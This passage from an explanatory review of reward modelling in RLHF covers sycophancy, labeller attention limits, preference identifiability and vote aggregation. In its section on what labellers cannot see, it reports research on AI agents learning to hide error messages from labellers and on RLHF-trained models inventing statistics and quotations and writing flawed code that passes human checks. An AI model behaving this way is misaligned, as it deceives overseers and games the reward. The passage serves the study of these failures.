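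Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. For a response y, let U be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. The change in g is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). With N at 16, a response in the middle of the ranking is about 2,000 times less likely to be produced than under the reference model, and one at the very top is 16 times more likely.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the scores back to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds with which labellers choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreeing responses win more than half the time. For example, if nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time and the tenth, which is absurd, wins only 1% of the time, agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons.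 But their average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. In each prompt, the user either asked a factual question and suggested a wrong answer, or challenged a correct answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." A language model answered each prompt 64 times when told to support the user's view and 64 times when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

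Correcting responses had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30–40%. That share was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger one did not help.

Next, the researchers used best-of-N selection on responses from a different model, which had no instructions to agree or correct. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had scored higher. A result like this was to be expected, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses, but it does show that a gap measured on artificial responses predicts how selection affects a model's ordinary ones. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

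The 30–40% may reflect more than a preference for agreement, because spurious features that occur together are hard to measure separately. A response written to support the user is likely to sound more encouraging and less hesitant, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length.

Results from actual training are mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before it began. Best-of-N selection with the same reward model made a related model less likely to give wrong answers or repeat mistakes to suit the user. Shapira and colleagues' formula is consistent with both results, because the covariance depends on the prompts and on what the reference model tends to write.

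### When labellers write the prompts

A labeller who doesn't share the user's belief may still favour an agreeable response because it seems kinder. Labellers may also favour it because they do share the belief, which is more likely if they wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on labels from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on labels from other people. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which led ChatGPT to flatter its users, raised similar questions about user feedback.

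None of the studies described here tested the conjecture directly. In all three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, people mostly judged answers to their own prompts, so authorship can't explain why the overall preference for agreement ranged from 1.5 points to 10.6. The datasets differ in their instructions, their labellers and the models that wrote the responses, so a proper test would give the same pairs of responses to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers.

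Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a more general problem with letting people label answers to their own prompts. They treat preference data like data from a medical study, in which the prompt and responses are the treatment and the label is the outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, comparing those patients with everyone else will misrepresent the drug's effect. The patients' health is a confounder, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

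One example is a group of users that includes medical experts. Experts ask more specialised questions, which tend to get answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers. A reward model that sees only the prompts and responses may learn that jargon is good in answers to specialised questions. That would be wrong for a patient who asks the same question after a diagnosis. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would remove the correlation between labellers' expertise and the questions they judge, but labellers would then have to guess what the prompt's author wanted.

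To measure the problem, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which the prompts labelled for helpfulness are very different from those labelled for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added artificial labels that judged each kind of prompt by the other standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave the reward model the standard used for each label. When the training data always paired ordinary requests with helpfulness and provocations with harmlessness, the model's accuracy on the opposite pairings was below 55%. Its accuracy improved as they mixed the pairings in the training data.

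Two changes to the network also improved on the basic model, but only when the data included some mixed pairings. One design used a single network to represent the text and separate final layers to score it for each standard. The other added a second network to predict the standard from that representation, and trained the first to make the prediction impossible. Learning from ordinary preference data is harder still, because nobody records which standard the labeller used.

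### Remedies that need no stated reasons

If developers know which trait they want to discourage, they can subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues propose replacing r(x, y) with

r(x, y) − λ A(x, y)

on prompts that express a false belief, where A is 1 if the response agrees and 0 otherwise. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

λ = β log(m₁ / m₀)

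or zero if this is negative. Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. In the earlier example, λ is 0.5 whatever the value of β, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. They prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the resulting one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would otherwise have produced.

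The result is purely theoretical, although the researchers cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty leaves the reference model's 30% agreement in place. It also requires software that can tell when a user is wrong and when a response agrees with the user, and the policy may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. A penalty on all agreement would be easier to apply, but it would punish the model for confirming true statements.

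Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation before the reward model scored each response. In best-of-N selection from a deliberately sycophantic model, the reward model selected truthful responses more often with this request than without it. Without the request, it selected a sycophantic response to the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the time, even with 4,096 responses to choose from. A scorer that always favoured the truth would have done so about 25% of the time.

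These remedies only work on a trait that someone has already identified. Yang and colleagues designed a method, CausalRM, to train a reward model to ignore spurious features that no one has specified. It splits the reward model's hidden state into two parts and computes the score from only one. A second network is trained to predict the labels from the other part, while the reward model is trained to remove from that part whatever makes the prediction possible. The two parts together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original hidden state, so the reward model can't discard what it doesn't need.

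On dialogue datasets it hadn't trained on, CausalRM predicted 62.3% of preferences, compared with 59.7% for an ordinary reward model. Its scores for maths solutions hardly varied with length. A policy trained with CausalRM through reinforcement learning solved 74.0% of problems from the two maths datasets used in training, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the ordinary reward model.

The researchers also tested for "sycophantic bias" using a stock phrase. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the others, then added it equally often to both in testing. On HH-RLHF, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary model and 1.7 for CausalRM. This is good evidence that CausalRM resists a planted phrase, but the test didn't involve any false beliefs.

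It is also unclear why the method should work on features that are harder to separate. The method separates what predicts the labels from what doesn't, and spurious features predict them. If length predicts the labels, for example, training favours keeping it in the part that produces the score and, because of the second network, removing it from the other part.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* instead corrects a reward model after training. The researchers altered responses to flip the model's rankings, then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's hidden state into many separate features, to find the features that became unusually active. Suppressing those features substantially reduced wrong rankings without retraining the model. But the researchers needed examples of the alterations to find the features, so the method may not help with a weakness nobody has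 looked for.

An AI judge can introduce the same bias as human labellers, although Shapira and colleagues suggest that supervision by explicit rules or by other models could avoid labellers' biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using a judge whose grading criteria emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they picked values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

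Developers can also change the data, either by asking labellers for their reasons or by choosing pairs in which the traits do not occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately varying one trait at a time instead of relying on the responses users happen to see. To separate accuracy from length, developers would collect more pairs in which the accurate answer is the shorter one. For sycophancy, they would collect more conversations in which the user is wrong and give labellers the time and sources to discover the mistake.

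## What human choices cannot reveal about what people value

Labellers with only a minute and no way to look things up often can't tell which of two answers is better, even if they would care about the difference once they knew of it. Suppose one of two answers to a medical question contains an invented dose. A pharmacist would always choose the other answer, but labellers without medical training might split almost evenly, and the reward model would then score the two answers as nearly equal.

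Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, treats each comparison label as a measurement made by someone with limited time and knowledge. In this model,

log-odds of choosing y₁ over y₂ = d + a × Δ

Here Δ is the true difference in value, which a labeller would find after considering everything relevant. The attention a, which is never negative, is how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default d covers whatever affects the choice regardless of Δ, such as a habit of picking the response on the left or the one in a familiar format. The Bradley-Terry model with true values as scores is the special case in which d is 0 and a is 1 for every pair.

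The formula is based on rational inattention, a theory from economics in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of finding out which option is better. If each unit of information takes effort κ, a person's best strategy gives log-odds of this form, with a = 1/κ. Attention is therefore high when a difference is easy to spot, as when one answer is gibberish, and low when spotting it takes research. Xing proves that the formula holds for an ideal chooser and then assumes that real labels follow it.

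### Close pairs and hidden differences

A pair can be hard to judge because the responses are about equally good, or because the difference between them is hard to see. Suppose two replies to the panicking presenter differ in value by 0.2, and labellers see the whole difference, so a is 1. The log-odds are 0.2, so 55% of labellers choose the better reply. Suppose the two medical answers differ by 4, but a is only 0.05. The log-odds are again 0.2, so 55% choose the better answer.

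A reward model fitted to these labels scores the two answers in each pair 0.2 points apart. That gap is right for the presenter, but it is far too small for the medical question, where one answer contains an invented dose. In Sharma and colleagues' analysis of HH-RLHF, the most influential trait had an effect of about 0.24 points, so a similar trait could be enough for a dangerous answer to close the gap.

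Hidden differences also make labels less informative. When labellers pay no attention and have no default, each label is as random as a coin toss and conveys nothing about value. Xing proves that, when attention is low, the information a label carries about the true difference shrinks with the square of a. In this example, a developer would need at least 81 labels to find out which medical answer is better with at most a 5% chance of error. If a were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the minimum would be about 8,100.

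This complicates the advice to ask people about pairs whose labels are hard to predict. Such a rule selects closely matched pairs, but also pairs whose differences are hidden from labellers, and it doesn't help labellers see those differences.

### A test for whether any scores fit

Variation in attention from pair to pair can also produce choices that no set of scores can reproduce. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for each pair are the difference between two scores. Going around a loop of comparisons, from A to B to C and back to A, the differences add up to

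(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

If the observed log-odds around any loop of comparisons don't sum to zero, no set of scores can match the win rates. The three responses in the discussion of reward models are an example.

Conversely, if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero and chains of comparisons connect all the responses, then the responses can be given consistent scores. We can give one response a score of 0 and score any other by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the first. Two chains can't give different scores, because following one out and the other back would make a loop with a nonzero sum.

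Equal attention passes the test because it multiplies every difference in value by the same number. Unequal attention generally fails it, and developers who fit scores anyway may get the wrong ranking. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds of the labels | Log-odds from the fitted scores |
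|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

All three majorities choose the better response. But the loop sums to ε + 5ε − ε, which is 5ε instead of zero. For small log-odds, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is nearly the same as minimising the squared errors. If the three pairs are equally common and C's score is fixed at 0, the best scores for A and B minimise

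(r_A − r_B − ε)² + (r_A − ε)² + (r_B − 5ε)²

Setting the two slopes to zero gives 2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε. The solution is r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3, so the reward model ranks B above A even though A is better and most labellers say so.

The ranking is still wrong when ε is as large as 0.4. Labellers then choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The fitted scores follow overall win rates, which are 64% for B and 60% for A. B ranks first because labellers easily see its advantage over C but have trouble seeing A's larger one. Collecting more labels on the same pairs would not correct the ranking and would make the developer more confident in it.

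Passing the test doesn't show that the scores measure value. Suppose labellers favour familiar formats, so that each response gets a bonus b for its format, and their attention a is the same for every pair. Each response's score is then a × value + b. The log-odds for each pair are the difference between the two scores, so they sum to zero around every loop. The reward model fits perfectly, but it scores the worse response higher whenever that response's advantage in b is larger than a times the difference in value.

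Xing applied the loop test to votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing whole language models instead of single responses. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs reduced the data from 57,477 votes on 64 models to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares. Chance alone produces some misfit, so Xing also simulated votes from a Bradley-Terry model. The misfit averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than one in a hundred.

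Scores therefore don't quite fit the votes, but the misfit is tiny, about 0.0013 bits per vote after allowing for chance, and it is less clear when ties count as half a win for each side. It also doesn't show that attention is the cause. The votes mix many prompts and voters, so a model that writes good code and bad poetry could produce loops even if all voters were fully attentive. Xing found the largest excess on coding prompts, as we would expect if hard judgements were the cause, but found none on maths prompts, where mistakes are often just as hard to spot.

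### Why more labels of the same kind don't help

Labels reveal the total d + a × Δ, but not its parts. Suppose 60% of labellers choose A over B, so that the log-odds are 0.4. These explanations all fit:

| Explanation | True difference (A minus B) | Attention | Default towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and labellers can tell | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but labellers hardly notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
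| A is worse, but labellers have a habit that favours it | −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

A million more labels on the same pair would give a more precise estimate of the log-odds, but they wouldn't rule out any of the three explanations. Adding more pairs wouldn't help either, because a developer can assume any values and any levels of attention, then choose a default for each pair that fits the labels. Value therefore isn't identifiable from comparison labels alone, in the sense defined in the previous section. A larger reward model doesn't change this, because it learns from the same labels.

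With further assumptions about labellers, a developer can still infer what they value. If labellers have no defaults, the response that a majority prefers is the better one. A developer who made this assumption and counted majorities in Xing's example would rank A, B and C correctly, although the fitted scores don't. To learn how much better one response is, the developer must also assume that attention is the same for every pair. The scores then give the values, up to an arbitrary scale and zero point. Developers can also design comparisons to cancel some defaults. For example, showing a pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds removes a constant preference for the response on the left.

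The problem extends beyond comparison labels. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine a machine that has a complete description of what a person would do in every situation and must infer what the person wants. They model the person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The machine can observe only the behavior that the reward function and planner produce together.

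Someone who orders tea every morning may like tea and act sensibly. They might also hate tea and always do the opposite of what would satisfy them, or want nothing and order tea by reflex. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner, meaning the process that turns a person's preferences into actions. Without assumptions about the planner, any policy a machine follows will, under some possible reward function, have a loss at least half as large as the worst that any policy could incur.

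Choosing the simplest explanation would not let the machine rule out the second and third, even though they seem needlessly odd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, the explanation that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex is about as simple as an explanation can be, because it only has to describe the behaviour. The explanation that the person wants the reverse and plans in reverse adds little more than two minus signs to the first explanation. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

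They also argue, without a proof, that the true explanation is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how large such effects are and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They conclude that a machine needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. People must share some of these, because they manage to understand one another. The Bradley-Terry model also contains one, because it treats labellers' departures from their values as random noise with no direction. Nobody building a chatbot seriously suspects that labellers want the opposite of what they choose, but the same reasoning applies to the ordinary question of whether labellers value long answers or merely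 pick them out of habit.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A machine could then predict the mistakes of someone in a hurry, but would have no reason to predict that someone would pursue the opposite of their goals. It would also give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that it may confuse what people want with what evolution favoured.

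### What labellers can't see or check

Even attentive labellers can miss things, because an AI agent may do most of its work out of their sight, as when it reads web pages or runs commands on a computer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse labellers who see only part of what happened, form beliefs about the rest, and choose whichever behaviour seems better on average under those beliefs. With unlimited labels of this kind, ordinary RLHF learns to rate behaviour by how good it looks to the labeller.

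Lang and colleagues give an example in which an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then a second package, CUDA. It can run the installation in a way that hides error messages. A labeller who sees no mention of CUDA in the log doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. If the labeller isn't suspicious enough, a log without an error looks better than one with an error, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In 2017, labellers made the same kind of mistake about a robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object.

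The opposite fault, overjustification, means giving up something of value to look good. In another example, the installation program prints nothing when it succeeds, and the labeller would rather not read a long log. But if the labeller tends to take silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to print the long log anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they have worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

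They prove that when the policies that look best to labellers are not actually the best, training produces at least one of these faults, provided the same events always look the same to the labeller. The proof assumes otherwise ideal labellers, so real ones could do worse. The result also covers DPO.

Lang and colleagues show that knowing what labellers believe sometimes helps to identify what they value. If a developer knew how likely labellers thought each possible explanation of a silent log was, the choices in the long-log example would determine the true values, up to a constant. The choices in the CUDA example still wouldn't, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, and labellers' choices can depend only on an average of the two cases. In four simulated tests where ordinary RLHF failed, taking the labeller's beliefs into account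 produced the best policy in three, one of them by luck according to the researchers. The simulations supplied those beliefs exactly, which no developer could do for a real labeller.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages by arguing for one of two answers. Two reward models scored the answers in separate runs, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. The reward for a program depended on whether it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

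Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Reinforcement learning raised the share of outputs they accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the outputs' accuracy. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
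| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics and quotations, and contradicted itself less. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote and were also harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, but still made more mistakes.

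A later check casts doubt on how much of this was due to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the ICLR machine-learning conference, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models hadn't seen the passages. The trained model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and in their reruns it chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

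When they used a newer model that could read the full passages, training with the Arena reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they gave the newer model the short passages, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original researchers told them that limiting the information was part of the design, since human judges often have limited information too.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, and without its human judges. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't rerun that task. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. In the question-answering task, the scorer couldn't check the answers because of the missing passages, so the model could earn reward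 only by arguing persuasively. The results are therefore best read as a case of what Lang and colleagues describe, and they are weak evidence that a model will mislead people when it is able to give honest answers.

### Measuring more than the choice

One response to these problems is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. In a standard model from psychology, evidence builds up at an average rate equal to the difference in value, with random fluctuations, until it reaches +½ or −½ and the person chooses y₁ or y₂. The average final position is the rate multiplied by the average time. If p is the share of choices that go to y₁, then

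difference in value = (p − ½) / average response time

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this relationship to help a model adapt to people it wasn't trained on, from examples of their choices. It proves that a model can't adapt to every possible set of preferences from comparison labels alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation. Response times are hard to predict, so *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a training loss in which small errors in predicting them don't bias the learned reward.

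Xing gives evidence from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew how much closer one bar was than the other, so Xing could measure how strongly this difference affected each person's choices. The effect varied sixfold between people. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much, but almost none about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

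Xing concludes that response times could separate close pairs from hidden differences. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the bars were in plain view. If labellers take in only a tenth of the relevant evidence, then in the model above evidence builds up a tenth as fast, just as it would if the true difference were a tenth of the size. The choices and response times would be the same in both cases. Response times should be more useful for identifying labellers who rushed, because they decide quickly even on pairs that others find difficult.

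Giving labellers more time should reveal some of what they miss. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people with three minutes per question were wrong 41–43% of the time even before the model was trained with reinforcement learning, although several readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers. But these were different people doing somewhat different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to time alone. Xing leaves a proper experiment on time, information and AI assistance to future work.

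The evidence for giving labellers more information is better. Liu and colleagues found that human checking of labels improved their reward model far more when the checkers had guidelines, a search engine and AI assistants, though their experiment doesn't show how much of the extra improvement came from the assistants. Wen and colleagues point out that few studies of AI assistance have tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which labellers most need help with.

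Software that looks for signs of deception inside the network isn't yet a substitute. One method detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. For agents, Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap labels based on partial logs with a few expensive ones based on everything that happened, or letting labellers question the agent about what they can't see. Questioning the agent would require some way to ensure that it answers truthfully.

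### Whether there is a preference to find

Xing's model assumes that the true difference Δ exists, so a labeller who looked hard enough would reach a definite answer. Many psychologists doubt that this is generally true. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold or made up their minds on the spot. In a 1964 study, people asked the same political questions at different times gave nearly random answers on several issues. In other experiments, people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating, or reacted differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate.

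Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, whose participants scored language model responses on a 100-point scale. Sometimes the same person scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Forty-four of those 136 pairs involved exactly the same text. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 contained nothing to have an opinion about. For example, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, people seemed to have judged the same response by different standards at different times. One participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

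These are ratings, and someone's use of a scale can drift without changing which of two responses they would choose. The 44 cases also don't show how often people are consistent, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. But comparisons can be inconsistent too, since people reversed some of their own choices after three days.

Another dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. When the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. People who were more consistent also rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. The scale may explain part of this link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested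 whether leaving these people out would produce a better reward model.

Even a thoughtful and consistent person may have no preference between two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one would risk severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. A person may find neither better without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A score can't represent this, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. A labeller who has to pick between two such responses still produces a label that looks like any other. Votes near 50–50 can therefore mean that people had no settled preference, that the responses were close in quality, or that labellers missed a difference between them.

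Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. People evaluate the options by several standards, such as honesty and kindness, weigh these against each other where they can, and then decide. A preference shows only the outcome, so to predict what the same person would want in an unfamiliar case, a developer would need to know the person's values and how the person weighs them.

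Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, even if developers could measure them perfectly. People's preferences change, and they adapt to circumstances that may be oppressive or addictive. Some preferences are unacceptable. An assistant might also satisfy its users by changing what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that testing whether an AI system satisfies people's preferences doesn't show whether the system respected their choices or successfully manipulated them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems meet standards suited to their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected agree on those standards.

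The critics still think comparison labels can be useful in many cases. Ghafouri and colleagues think that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, training on that weak preference can be reasonable, as long as the variation doesn't come from incidental differences in wording or order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learned rewards can be suitable for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or helping with maths homework, where people are willing to trade comfort against time or brevity against correctness. They point out that labellers usually judge something specific, such as how well a response follows instructions, rather than what would be best for the user's life as a whole.

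Applying a standard for good assistants still requires human judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a particular reply to a panicking presenter meets the standard, and people may find it easier to compare two replies than to spell out what the standard requires. A labeller can make that comparison without having had any preference about such replies beforehand. The choice between satisfying preferences and building a good assistant matters most when the labels conflict with the standard. If labellers reliably choose flattery, a developer who aims to satisfy preferences has a reason to train the model to flatter, while one who aims to build a good assistant has a reason to overrule the labels.

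## How labels from people who disagree are combined

Two labellers can both know exactly what they want and still pick opposite responses. A developer who pools their labels and fits a single score to them gets a compromise between the two, usually without having decided what kind it should be.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find more helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most students slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

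The reward model receives the prompt and the responses, but not the student's income. Income is therefore part of the hidden context, which is everything that influenced a label but isn't given to the reward model. Hidden context also includes the labeller's identity, the standard they applied and any slip they made. If a student writes in the prompt that their parents can't pay for college, their income is no longer hidden, and the reward model can learn to score the grant highly for such prompts.

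Suppose 80% of customers always choose the response that doesn't mention the grant and 20% always choose the one that does. The log-odds against mentioning the grant are ln 4, or about 1.4. If the reference model mentions the grant half the time, the ideal policy with β at 0.1 mentions it about once in a million responses. The labels would be the same whether the 20% cared a little about the grant or couldn't go to college without it.

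### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting one score per response to pooled labels ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

The reason is that the loss is lowest where its slope is zero. For the score of a response y, that slope is proportional to

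Σ [σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − p(y, y′)]

where the sum runs over the other responses y′, and p(y, y′) is the share of labellers who choose y over y′. When this is zero, the average win rate that the model predicts for y equals the one in the labels. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against any given rival, and so a higher predicted average. The scores must therefore put the responses in the same order as their average win rates.

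For example, suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of labellers prefer A to both B and C. With C's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, and the model predicts that only 42% of labellers would choose A over B. If β is 0.1, a policy that starts out writing A and B equally often would end up writing B about 21 times as often as A.

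If C is removed from the comparisons, A comes first and the same policy would write A about 58 times as often as B, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. A also comes first if C is kept but the A–C and B–C comparisons are each less than half as common as the A–B comparisons.

B is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of labellers rank A last. But whether B wins depends on how often the people collecting the labels chose to show C, a response that hardly anyone would want the model to write.

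In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that DPO also ranks responses by Borda count. To see how often the choice of comparisons could affect the ranking, they took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents liked each answer option, then calculated Borda counts for different mixes of comparisons. Changing the mix altered the ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. For half of the affected questions, replacing less than a quarter of the alternatives in the comparisons with other options was enough. The respondents had never compared options in pairs, so the result depends on the estimates, but it suggests that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

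### Strength of preference

Borda count gives every win the same weight, regardless of how strongly the labeller prefers the winner. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of reader. One type strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but medium summaries narrowly win on Borda count. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that the usual way of pooling labels gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

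This can also be an advantage, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

No algorithm can recover the average value from the same labels. Suppose half of the labellers value A 3 points more than B, and the other half value it 1 point less. A is then better by 1 point on average. If the first half instead value A 1 point more and the other half value it 3 points less, B is better by 1 point on average. In both cases, labellers who always choose what they prefer split 50–50. Shirali and colleagues prove that the average also can't be learned from anonymous labels when people choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

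Pooling labels works better when hidden context acts like random error. If it shifts each labeller's view of every response by an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution, the fitted scores rank the responses by average value. Pooling is therefore useful for averaging out slips of attention, but not for settling a conflict between rich and poor students.

Developers can also choose a different voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that several rules can be applied using a network trained to predict the winner of each pair without scoring individual responses. Copeland's rule, for example, ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by a majority, and it puts A first with or without C. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) describes two ways to train a policy on such pairwise predictions. One of them, Nash learning, trains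 a policy to do well against any rival policy. Without a KL penalty, the resulting policy would always write A in this example. But no voting rule can account for how much the 40% dislike A, because the labels don't contain that information.

### A reason to lie

Borda count can reward labellers for misreporting their preferences. A's supporters in the example already choose A every time, but they can lower B's score by claiming to prefer C to B. If just over 20% of all labellers do this, B's average win rate falls below 60% and A comes first.

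Siththaranjan and colleagues take this point from voting theory and don't report any cases of labellers lying about their preferences. A hired labeller has little to gain by lying and seldom knows which other responses are being considered. An organised group of users voting on a public chatbot's answers might have a reason to lie and know what the other responses are.

### Predicting a range of scores

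A first step towards dealing with hidden context is to find out where it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, the network outputs an average m and a spread s, and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

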